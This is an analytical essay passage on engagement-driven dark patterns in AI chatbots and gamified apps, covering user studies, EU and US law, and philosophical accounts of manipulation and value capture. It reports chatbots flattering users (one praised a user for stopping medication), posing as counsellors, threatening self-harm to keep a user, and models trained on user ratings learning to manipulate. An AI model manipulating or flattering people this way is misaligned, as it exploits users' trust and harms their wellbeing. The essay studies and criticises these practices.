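Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed the dark pattern when a user asked what colour of light would help them sleep and the chatbot recommended particular lamps to buy. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 29 noticed. But only 19 noticed the padded answer and 17 the excessive flattery, which are two of the three engagement patterns. Participants tended to see long answers as thorough and flattery as polite. One found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and felt deceived only after comparing the praise with the more careful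 reply.

Simulated intimacy, the third engagement pattern, also alerted 31 people. But the scenario involved a chatbot playing a Disney princess who became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, and a subtler case, such as an AI tutor saying it enjoyed the evening, would be much easier to miss.

Participants didn't always mind a pattern once they recognised it. In 57 of 310 such cases, or 18%, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One of 31 people preferred the reply with product recommendations, but eight of 25 preferred the flattering one. (The paper counts 25 people here although only 17 had noticed the flattery, perhaps because others agreed that it was manipulative once the interviewer explained it.) One participant said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

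People probably notice less manipulation in ordinary use than they did in this study. The interviewer asked participants directly about manipulation and showed them a clean reply for comparison, and none of them was relying on the chatbot for anything. The study also had no scenario with points, a streak or a goodbye. It is decent evidence that young, experienced users fail to notice flattery, but it can't show how many would object to cue B or cue C.

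### How the lists classify the tutor's cues

None of these papers discusses a tutor like the Spanish one, but their definitions are clear enough to try out on its three cues:

| Cue | Zagal and colleagues (games) | Mathur and colleagues (six attributes) | Shi and colleagues (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: progress report | No match | No match | No match |
| B: streak warning | Playing by appointment, but an exception may apply | Unequal burdens, arguably | Fits the engagement category but none of its patterns |
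| C: affectionate appeal to stay | Partial match: social obligation | Unequal burdens; false beliefs if the affection misleads | Simulated emotional intimacy |

Cue A passes every test, which seems right for a single accurate score. But it could lead the user to spend six months on verbs and hardly practice speaking, and none of the lists would cover that.

Cue B causes the most disagreement. The user has to turn up before midnight or lose something, as in FarmVille. But Zagal and colleagues say that playing by appointment isn't dark if players can progress without keeping the appointments. Some Pokémon games, for instance, have creatures that come out only at night, but players can finish the game without catching them. The tutor's lessons stay open to someone who has lost a streak, so the exception seems to apply. It may not apply to a user who has come to see the streak itself as the progress.

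Under Mathur and colleagues' attributes, the streak makes stopping more burdensome than continuing, but it doesn't hide anything or create a false belief. The tutor's midnight deadline has a real effect, though only because the company decided that it should. By contrast, in an earlier study of shopping sites, more than 40% of countdown timers either restarted when they ran out or made no difference to the offer.

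Shi and colleagues' list covers cue C best because it was written with chatbots in mind. The games list comes close with a question about whether players are likely to feel they must play mainly out of social obligation. Zagal and colleagues were thinking of obligations to real friends and relatives, such as those of the FarmVille player who recruited her husband, her sisters and her son so her farm could grow. A companion chatbot can create the obligation without anyone else joining.

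### The same streak for two users

Suppose two people each have a 120-day streak with the Spanish tutor. One does a full lesson every evening and would have given up in the third week without the counter. The other does the shortest lesson at ten to midnight and no longer cares about learning to hold a conversation. Both see the same counter and get the same warnings, so a taxonomy of designs has to give both streaks the same label, which would be wrong for one of them.

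Deterding, Stenros and Montola raise a version of this problem in *Against "Dark Game Design Patterns"* (2020). They point out that Zagal and colleagues (2013) make darkness depend on what designers intend and what players agree to, but then label features of games as dark in themselves. They also complain that Zagal and colleagues never say which ethical theory they rely on and have no data on what players find objectionable. They conclude that the labels reflect personal taste and a bias against the casual and social games that were then becoming popular. The charge of bias is only partly fair, because the 2013 paper repeatedly discusses big traditional games such as World of Warcraft and Call of Duty as well as FarmVille.

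Zagal and colleagues anticipated some of this, writing that "much of the darkness comes from its use and context". They suggested asking whether a pattern supports the way a person wants to play. If most players have to put up with a pattern that doesn't support how they want to play, it can be considered dark. An appointment mechanic can suit people who want to play less, because harvesting the day's crops gives them a good reason to stop.

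Zagal and colleagues also argued that a pattern stops being dark once players understand it well enough to consent to it. This seems too generous to streaks. Horne knew exactly how his Duolingo streak worked and still compared it to a hostage situation. Zagal and colleagues themselves note that people find it hard to act against their biases even when they know about them.

Mathur and colleagues propose measuring a design's effect by comparing it with a version that lacks the suspect element. Someone must then decide how large a difference is too large. Legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz suggested calling a design a dark pattern if it more than doubles the share of people who accept an offer. Above that level, any one person's acceptance is more likely than not due to the design.

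In the 30-day example, the streak warning falls well short of doubling the user's chance of returning, which is at most 0.8 with the warning and 0.6 with the progress report. But the doubling test measures only the strength of an influence, so it would fail a text message that doubled the number of patients who took their medicine and pass a weak nudge that reliably wasted people's evenings. The test also averages over all users, so, like a list, it can't distinguish between the two 120-day streaks.

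Deterding and colleagues accept that Zagal's questions, such as whether players will regret the time they spent, are a good starting point for research. The lists are probably best used the same way. An auditor can use them to choose which parts of a product to examine, and then has to find out how those parts affect users.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a breach, a regulator has to show that:

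1. the AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have; and
3. this causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The company doesn't have to intend the harm. Under the European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, the ban can cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, even though the word "purposefully" might seem to exempt them. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to manipulate people this way. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, however.

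A streak would probably not meet the first part of the test, because the counter is accurate and its purpose is obvious. The preamble to the Act also says that common and legitimate commercial practices aren't manipulative in themselves.

A farewell appeal comes closer to meeting the test. Telling users that their leaving will hurt the chatbot is arguably deceptive, and De Freitas and his co-authors have experimental evidence that such replies change what people do. Harm is harder to show, because their most effective reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer. The preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator might have a case if a companion chatbot had kept someone up every night for months. The regulator would need good evidence about that person or people like them, because the existing research on chatbot addiction is too weak to replace it.

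Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. A regulator must again show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies how individual children behave and gives them personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. So a gamified nudge can be illegal, at least when it is aimed at children. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, although a lawyer might try to fit it under a person's social situation.

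### Other European rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or that otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. A regulator doesn't have to prove any harm to establish a breach.

The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with a tutor doesn't fit that definition, though an app where users publish characters for others to talk to might partly fit. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, which removes many of the cases where it would be useful.

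The article gives three examples of practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: making some choices more prominent, asking users again about something they have already decided, and making it harder to leave a service than to join it. A chatbot's farewell appeal partly resembles the second, because it reopens the user's decision to stop. A streak on a social network such as Snapchat would at least be within the law's scope, but a regulator would have to show that it materially impaired people's decisions.

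The Commission has already acted against one points scheme, using another part of the same Act. In 2024 TikTok Lite began giving users in France and Spain points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings on the ground that TikTok hadn't properly assessed the risks beforehand, including the risk of addiction. It didn't need to prove that anyone had become addicted. TikTok withdrew the scheme from the EU and made a binding commitment not to bring it back. Only the very largest platforms and search engines have this duty to assess risks, so a small companion app wouldn't have it.

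The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may best fit cue C. It forbids practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. The Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service among the decisions the directive protects. A regulator could therefore rely on evidence like De Freitas's without showing significant harm. It would still have to persuade a court that pleading with a customer is unprofessional, and that the average consumer, or the average member of a vulnerable group, would give in to it. Both points would be harder to prove for a streak that users understand and can ignore.

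The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, which is meant to address dark patterns and addictive design, among other things. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, so regulators can't enforce it yet. The Act could change the legal status of streaks more than any existing rule if it restricts particular features rather than only repeating the general ban on distorting people's choices.

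### Law in the United States

The main federal rule, which is much older than chatbots, lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive or unfair practices. As Mathur and colleagues explain, a practice is deceptive if it would mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

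An accurate streak counter isn't deceptive, and users can avoid it by closing the app. A chatbot's plea for a user to stay might deceive people if it made them believe that the chatbot suffered when they left. But a minute of someone's time isn't a substantial injury, so the plea would be hard to challenge as an unfair practice, just as it would be under the AI Act.

The FTC has had more success when dark patterns cost people money. Gray and colleagues mention the $245 million Epic Games had to pay over designs that pushed Fortnite players into buying things. An AI companion that starts an argument and then charges the user for the extra messages needed to make up would be a more promising target than one that just asks the user to stay.

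California's privacy law defines a dark pattern far more broadly, as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision-making, or choice". A streak that took over someone's evenings might well qualify. But the law uses the definition only to decide whether people have validly consented to the use of their data, so it doesn't cover how a tutor gets them to come back.

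The state's companion chatbot law, SB 243, came closer to regulating gamified nudges. An early version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging people to use the chatbot more. The provision on unpredictable rewards would have covered random card draws like Linky's. Streaks are predictable, so only the provision on encouraging use could have covered them, and it was broad enough to cover cue C and possibly a polite reminder.

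Legislators removed the clause before passing the bill in September 2025, so the law took effect in January 2026 without any restriction on rewards or appeals to users to stay. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for customer service bots and some other tools. An ordinary language-tutoring chatbot probably falls outside the law, but one that offers friendship levels might not.

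Companies covered by SB 243 must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours, but SB 243 doesn't stop the chatbot from asking the child to stay when they try to take one. People who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

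## When an influence counts as manipulation

Many of the laws and lists of dark patterns depend on the word "manipulative". Philosophers have proposed at least half a dozen definitions, and nearly all have awkward counterexamples. Most of the definitions count the Spanish tutor's affectionate appeal to stay (cue C) as manipulation, but not its progress report (cue A). They disagree about the streak warning (cue B). The most useful definitions for AI systems are those based on why the system selected a cue, because they don't require anyone to have intended to manipulate. An influence can be manipulative without being morally wrong.

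### Manipulation, persuasion and coercion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it is wrong. If manipulation were defined as wrongful influence, calling a streak manipulative would only repeat that it is wrong, without explaining why. The philosopher Allen Wood prefers a neutral definition for this reason. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) mentions his example of a politician who silences a heckler with skilful manipulation instead of having security guards remove him, which many people would admire.

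Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. Persuading someone means offering reasons and letting them weigh those reasons, as an AI tutor does when it explains why regular practice helps. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse. The tutor would be coercing its user if it threatened to publish their private conversations unless they practised.

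A lot of ordinary influence falls between argument and coercion, so defining manipulation as everything in between seems too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may tell a smoker nothing new. A job applicant wears a suit to the interview, which is poor evidence of what they are usually like. A Spanish teacher's enthusiasm for Lorca isn't an argument, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Anyone who accepted the broad definition and also thought manipulation always wrong would have to give up every influence except argument.

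Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for a clear case that it gets wrong. This works only if people agree on the clear cases, and Jongepier and Klenk warn that intuitions about these cases may be shared only by philosophers in rich Western countries.

### Hidden influence

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition explains why manipulation seems opposed to reason, since people can't weigh or resist an influence they don't notice. It also distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both have to happen in the open, because a threat, for example, doesn't work if nobody notices it.

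The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure among common manipulative tactics, though all three are hard to miss. This is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. On that view, the Spanish tutor's streak counter (cue B) isn't manipulation, however much it bothers the user, because it is just as visible and the user can guess that the company would like them to come back. The view also implies that Horne, who compared his Duolingo streak to a hostage situation, would have been misusing the word if he had called it manipulative.

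Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that something other than the cue is hidden. Radim Bělohrad argues that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones. With an AI tutor, the selection process might be hidden, because users see the warning but not the records showing that warnings at 9 p.m. work well on people like them. This is a fair point about personalized cues, but it doesn't apply to a teenager whose aim in nagging for a phone is obvious, or to a streak counter that treats every user alike.

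*More than Just a Game* (Kim and Werbach, 2016), a paper on the ethics of gamification, starts from Alan Strudler's version of the idea, which counts an influence as manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of how it works. One could test for this by explaining the influence to the person and seeing whether it still works. By this test, cue C is more likely to be manipulation than cue B. Noticing the manipulation seems to weaken appeals like those De Freitas studied, but Horne's streak still influenced him after he understood it.

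### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that a manipulator can move. Each lever has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should fit what the person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from the setting he himself considers ideal.

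One of Noggle's examples resembles cue C. Hansel and Gretel agree to take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. Hansel sulks. He doesn't lie or tell her anything new, but he tries to make his wishes count for more than they should, given their agreement. Similarly, when the tutor tells a departing user how much it enjoyed the evening, its supposed feelings gain weight in a decision that should depend on the user's own plans.

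This view is attractive partly because it doesn't rule out any method in itself. A psychologist can use conditioning as therapy, to instil desires that a patient thinks she has reason to have, but the same technique could be used for brainwashing. A vivid description of starving children can be a sincere appeal or a way of playing on someone's feelings. For Noggle, the difference depends on which way the influencer means to move the person. One company could therefore use a streak to help users while another uses the same streak to manipulate them.

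Noggle judges the right direction by the influencer's own opinion, even if that opinion is foolish, because he wants manipulation to resemble lying. Someone who sincerely claims that the earth is flat isn't lying. On this view, a product manager who honestly believed that a long streak was worth losing sleep over wouldn't be manipulating anyone by promoting it.

Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition is similar but omits the influencer's intent. She adds that the influence must typically, or probably in the particular case, go against the person's interests. This condition could distinguish between the two people with 120-day streaks. The person who does only enough to keep the streak going has a much better claim to have been manipulated than the one who does full lessons, whose interests the streak serves.

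In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk offers counterexamples to the trickery view. In one, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins votes with good arguments for protecting it. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, yet she seems to have manipulated them. In another, a husband tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the food he has cooked. If he means it, she has a real reason to eat, and her fear for him is appropriate.

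The trickery view applies better to the chatbot equivalent. A companion chatbot told one of Chen and Hiniker's participants that it would kill itself if she left. The chatbot was not alive, so any fear for its safety would have rested on a false belief.

### Pressure and mistakes

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described manipulation as a form of pressure in their 1986 history of informed consent. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Refusing would have been awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. On this view, manipulation falls naturally between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies the most. The view also explains nagging and emotional blackmail.

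Defining manipulation as pressure doesn't explain Shakespeare's Iago, who destroys Othello mainly with insinuations and a misplaced handkerchief. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. In 1978 Joel Rudinow had already combined pressure and deception, defining manipulation as influence that uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness. This definition fits more cases, but it doesn't explain what deceiving people and playing on their weaknesses have in common.

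In his 2025 Mistake Account, Noggle argues that trickery and pressure both get people to make mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their own judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. An example is someone who thinks it is time for bed but does another lesson because the tutor keeps asking.

Pressure may not always work by causing a mistake, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites doubts raised by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. In one of Klenk's examples, Taylor hates drinking but needs a cheap room in an expensive city, so he drinks with the others in his fraternity house to keep his place there. If the room is worth it to him, he isn't making a mistake, and the Mistake Account would imply that his housemates didn't manipulate him.

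The pressure view and the Mistake Account also differ on visible streaks. On the pressure view, it matters that the user loses something by stopping and that the company arranged this loss. This applies to everyone with a streak, and the pressure grows as the streak gets longer.

On the Mistake Account, the same warning can manipulate one user and help another, and it might even have both effects on the same person on different days. A user who wants to practise but tends to give up may need the streak to overcome akrasia (acting against one's better judgment). But the warning causes akrasia when it leads a user to reach for the phone at ten to midnight while thinking they ought to be asleep.

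A user who has come to value the streak for its own sake is harder to classify. He isn't acting against his judgement, because he now thinks saving the streak is the best use of his evening. On the Mistake Account, this is manipulation only if the new judgement is itself faulty, which is hard to show if he knowingly accepted value capture.

### Disregard for reasons

According to Klenk, a manipulator chooses a method of influence because it works and doesn't care whether it helps the other person see their reasons, whereas a persuader chooses one because it will help them do so. He presented this view in a 2022 article and in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, where he calls manipulation negligent influence. A method can reveal reasons without argument, for example through a picture or a display of emotion that helps the person recognise a reason and act on it.

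Klenk sets two conditions, and anyone who breaks either of them is manipulating:

1. If the method hadn't revealed reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. The method does reveal reasons to the person.

The politician with good environmental arguments does not meet the first condition, because she would have used bad arguments if they had won more votes. Klenk compares manipulators to bullshitters, whom the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described as people who don't care whether what they say is true.

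This description fits a bandit algorithm well. Duolingo's algorithm would replace a thoughtful reminder with a guilt-inducing one if the second performed better. If the Spanish tutor selects its cues this way, cues A, B and C all count as manipulation. Cue A, the progress report, is accurate and may give the user a good reason to practise, but an algorithm that rewards only return visits would have sent something unrelated, such as a horoscope, if that had brought more users back.

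Giving the algorithm a better goal wouldn't change this conclusion. A tutor that maximised words learned would be better for its user, but it would still send whatever raised the count. Klenk thinks someone who cares about the outcome but not the method can still be a manipulator. His example is a school cafeteria manager who puts the healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it.

Many people will feel this account stretches the word "manipulation" too far, since it also makes a manipulator of the job applicant who wears a suit because suits work on interviewers. Jongepier and Klenk accept that the account may be too far from ordinary usage. But Klenk doesn't think all manipulation is wrong. It is wrong when the situation calls for persuasion instead. For instance, parents needn't give a toddler reasons for everything, but they owe a teenager many more.

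### Cohen's cluster of features

Cohen gave up on a strict definition in his 2025 book. He lists features that make an influence more or less manipulative, none of which is essential:

- an intention to operate the person like a machine
- getting into the person's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- a lack of openness
- effects that the person doesn't want
- a departure from what people would expect in that situation

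So many definitions have failed that Cohen may well be right. Jongepier and Klenk quote Sophie Grace Chappell's helpful comparison with mountains, which geologists study and climbers climb even though "mountain" has no exact definition.

A definition with no essential parts is hard to refute with a counterexample, but it is also hard to use to settle an argument. Cue C has most of the features Cohen lists. Cue B plays on people's dislike of losing things, and some users don't want its effects, but it is open and most people expect it in a language app. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether cue B is manipulation.

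### The three cues under each definition

These philosophers didn't have the Spanish tutor in mind, but their definitions can be applied to its cues:

| Definition | A: progress report | B: streak warning | C: affectionate appeal to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No, unless a hidden selection process counts | Yes, if the user doesn't realise what the affection is for |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the designer thinks the streak deserves less weight than the warning gives it | Yes, if the designer thinks the feelings it arouses are inappropriate |
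| Trickery against the user's interests (Barnhill, 2014) | No | Possibly, for a user whom the streak harms | Possibly, but the extra practice may be in the user's interests |
| Pressure | No | Yes, increasingly as the streak grows | Yes |
| Mistake Account | No | Only if the user acts against their own judgement or has a faulty one | Usually |
| Disregard for reasons | Yes, if the tutor sends it only because it works | Yes, if the tutor sends it only because it works | Yes, if the tutor sends it only because it works |
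| Cluster of features | No | Borderline | Yes, fairly clearly |

In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Moti Gorin argues that all gamification is manipulative, including streak counts. A game's made-up goals and rules give players reasons to act that exist only because of the game. Gamification adds these reasons to activities where other reasons ought to guide people. A recovering alcoholic, for example, has excellent reasons to stay sober that don't include earning a coin.

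Kim and Werbach don't think gamification is manipulative in itself. They point out that a teacher who motivates students with good grades isn't wrongfully manipulating them. Their disagreement with Gorin is partly about words, because he uses "manipulation" neutrally and considers sobriety coins generally acceptable. He sees nothing wrong with a parent turning a small child's meals into a game. His definition is still a strange fit for someone who starts a streak because they know their good reasons for learning Spanish won't motivate them to study.

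### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Noggle's 1996 definition of manipulation requires someone who means to lead another person astray. Gorin also thinks that only people can truly manipulate. When a chef puts on gloves to grip a knife better, the chef is manipulating the knife, and it would be odd to say that the gloves are. He regards gamified apps as similar tools, which help some people manipulate others.

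The comparison is less convincing when software finds its own methods. A chef knows what the gloves do, but in the 30-day example nobody at the company needed to know what cue B would do to the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says an algorithm designed to increase engagement could plausibly settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person chose them.

Jessica Pepp and colleagues, in another chapter of the same book, propose that an influence can be manipulation only if the behaviour or feature behind it exists partly because it tends to influence people in that way. This allows for manipulation by machines without counting everything that misleads people. If Jane is superstitious about stepping on cracks in the pavement and mistakes a thin line of mud for one, the mud gives her a false belief and a needless fear. It doesn't manipulate her, because its tendency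 to frighten people like her isn't why it's there. A bandit algorithm that keeps sending a guilt-inducing reminder does meet the condition, since it keeps sending the reminder because it works.

This condition is necessary, but another definition, such as Barnhill's, has to supply the rest. Whether a cue meets it depends on how the cue arose. Pleading with departing users meets the condition if companion apps learned it through training for engagement, but may not if they merely picked it up from romantic fiction, even though users read the same words.

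People can also manipulate without fully meaning to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

Designers sometimes supply the intention that software lacks, for example by instructing a companion chatbot to talk users out of leaving. But often a company only intends to raise a number, such as daily users, and leaves the method to the software. That probably doesn't meet Noggle's 1996 definition, because nobody at the company is trying to give users beliefs, desires or emotions that the company considers faulty. Under that definition, a company could avoid the charge of manipulation by never finding out how its cues work. On Klenk's view, that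 kind of indifference makes the influence manipulative.

Definitions based on intention face another problem. Williams and colleagues' model justified its harmful advice as good for the user. If that reasoning were sincere, the model would be a misguided adviser rather than a manipulator under Noggle's 1996 definition.

Klenk's view has its own difficulty with machines, because it seems strange to call a bandit algorithm negligent for lacking a concern it could never have. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether a manipulator must be capable of such concern. One solution is to look at the designers instead, and to call a system manipulative if they didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing people manipulatively.

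This seems the best option for deciding whom to blame. Noggle objected to definitions that allow people to manipulate unknowingly, because it makes little sense to forbid something if people can't tell when they are doing it. That objection is good when applied to a sulking friend but weaker for a company, which can run an experiment to find out what its cues do.

### When manipulation is wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could get a terrorist to reveal the location of a bomb by making her feel guilty, most people would want him to do it. A more common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, meaning wrong unless something justifies it. In the bomb case, saving lives outweighs the wrong, although it would have been better to learn the location honestly. A footballer who feints to one side does nothing wrong, because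 trickery is part of the game. Baron defends a view that allows for both manipulation whose wrong is outweighed and manipulation that isn't wrong at all.

It is hard to say which rules apply to a gamified app. Kim and Werbach note that poker players consent to bluffing, while someone using the running app Nike+ is both playing a game and exercising in the real world. Calling the tutor's streak a game doesn't excuse it if the user loses sleep.

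Cohen denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier. If manipulation includes all this, he is probably right, but we would still need to know what makes the bad cases bad.

Harm clearly makes manipulation worse and is the most obvious reason to object to it, but people also object to being manipulated for their own good. If only harm mattered, there would be little reason to object to Jessie's most effective appeal, because it took so little of people's time.

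Gamification can also do harm in ways that have little to do with manipulation. Kim and Werbach describe a screen that ranked housekeeping staff at Disneyland hotels in California by performance. Workers called it "the electronic whip", and some skipped bathroom breaks. Telling them more about their rankings would only have added to the humiliation. Kim and Werbach also mention fatal crashes involving cyclists who were allegedly concentrating on the game in the Strava app instead of on safety.

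Another explanation is that manipulation interferes with people's autonomy, their ability to run their own lives. This fits many cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which manipulation seems to protect autonomy. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. On a much smaller scale, a streak can keep someone to a decision to practise every evening. It would still be better for Irving to help Tonya without manipulating her, which suggests that there is something morally bad about manipulation even when it supports a person's own choice.

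Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, because people who have been manipulated still make their own choices. She also thinks some manipulation is benign or even valuable, as in courtship. But false information and pressure make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen, and that seems to be a loss of autonomy too. Gorin goes further and describes gamification as a form of domination, in which one person's behaviour depends on another's arbitrary will, though he isn't yet sure what the moral significance of this is.

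Kim and Werbach also base their account of wrongful manipulation on autonomy. They think gamification is wrongfully manipulative when it unjustifiably interferes with rational self-reflection, and they discuss addiction and distraction as ways it might do so. Their example of distraction is Cow Clicker, a game in which players clicked on virtual cows every eight hours, solely for virtual rewards. The game designer Ian Bogost created it to show what was wrong with such games. It attracted more than 50,000 players, one of whom clicked a cow over 100,000 times.

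Kim and Werbach suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a gamified activity is probably manipulative if the player would conclude, on rational reflection, that the time would have been better spent on something else. This is a useful warning sign, but people also regret watching dull films that didn't manipulate them. The rule could also miss some manipulation, because a user who has come to love his streak may approve of it after careful thought. Reflective endorsement is a stricter test, since he would also have to approve after learning how the streak had influenced him.

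To avoid manipulating users, companies need to be open about what they are doing. Kim and Werbach discuss the ESP Game, in which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn got players to label images for fun. Players might reasonably want to know whether their labels were helping academic research, a commercial search engine or a pornography website. But disclosure and consent aren't always enough. An employee who knows all about a compulsory game at work may have no way to refuse it except by resigning.

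### Whether some framing is unavoidable

A company might reply that it has to present choices in some way, and that choosing an influence deliberately isn't manipulative if people can't avoid being influenced. For example, a surgeon must mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and a cafeteria must put something at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. He takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse pushing his rival off the train.

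The defence hardly applies to cue B, because no tutor has to count consecutive days, and GitHub removed its streak counters. The defence isn't much stronger for cue C. The tutor has to respond when a user says goodbye, but it could just say goodbye, as Flourish did.

The defence is strongest for cue A, since the tutor has to put either the 18 correct verbs or the two mistakes first. It could start with the correct verbs to show a beginner how far they have come, or with the mistakes because those are the verbs to practise. It could also start with whichever has brought more users back the next day.

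## When a score changes what the user values

Someone can come to care about a score more than about the thing it measures, even if nobody has manipulated them. C. Thi Nguyen argues that people lose something even when they choose this change, while Michael Ridge argues that adopting a cruder value sometimes makes a person's life go better. Each is right about some streaks, but neither settles whether to judge the Spanish tutor by what its user wanted at the start or wants now, and there may be no general answer. The most useful test is whether the user can still change or drop the measure when it stops helping.

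### How value capture happens

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, looking forward to museums, operas and dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Steps were the only one of these things they had a clear number for, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

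He calls this value capture, and it has three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, which is usually simplified, standardized or expressed as a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate how they reason and decide in that part of life.

Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools. Before the rankings, students read about schools, visited them and talked to people. Some schools specialized in academic research, others in corporate law or social activism, so students had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked one.

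The schools changed too, because those whose missions the ranking formula ignored fell in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants. But a dean who tries to raise the school's rank to keep donors may still believe in the old mission. Nguyen thinks the students changed more deeply. Some may have had no settled view of what they wanted, and used the ranking instead of forming one.

A person can use a score without being captured by it. Nguyen imagines counting his steps to feel less clumsy and broken after too much time at a laptop. The step count remains a proxy under his control because, after a few months, he asks whether his body does feel better and then keeps, changes or drops the target.

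Capture can replace a whole value, as when someone enters a profession for joy and ends up caring only about money. Such people describe their values differently from before. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people still describe their values the same way. An academic may still say that she wants truth and understanding, but she judges each of her articles by its citations and writes the next one accordingly.

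A user of the Spanish tutor could be in any of these positions. One user checks every month whether the streak is helping them talk to people. Another says that the streak is now the point. A third still wants to hold a conversation, but judges whether an evening went well by the counter. If the company surveyed its users about their goals, the third user's answer would be reassuring, but it wouldn't show that they judge their evenings by the counter. Application capture can also happen without a streak, since a user could judge every evening by the verb score in the progress report (cue A).

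The change can be slow. Nguyen told Science Friday that when he took up dieting, climbing and philosophy, he could mostly ignore the scores, but he gradually came to care about them directly.

Cooperman (2026) describes something close to this in *Our Gamified Lives*. She loathes competition, but found herself coming home tired and rushing to finish her Duolingo Spanish before midnight. It took her months to notice that the app was making her nervous. She moved to a rival app, Babbel, which also reports her streak and gives her no way to remove it. Her case is hard to classify because the streak dictated how she spent her evenings for a while, and she felt relieved "for the first unthinking second" when Duolingo saved it, yet she says she never wanted a streak.

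### Capture that nobody hides or forces

People often buy a Fitbit because they expect the step count to motivate them. They know roughly how this works and want it to. Nguyen counts this as value capture if the step count comes to dominate what they value, and he thinks it still has a downside.

When a score changes what someone values, the value no longer fits that person. Nguyen borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's account of how people improve their values. They try out a goal, notice whether living by it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them gracefully, and he came home happy. Someone who treats the scale as the whole point of climbing has stopped paying attention to feelings like these.

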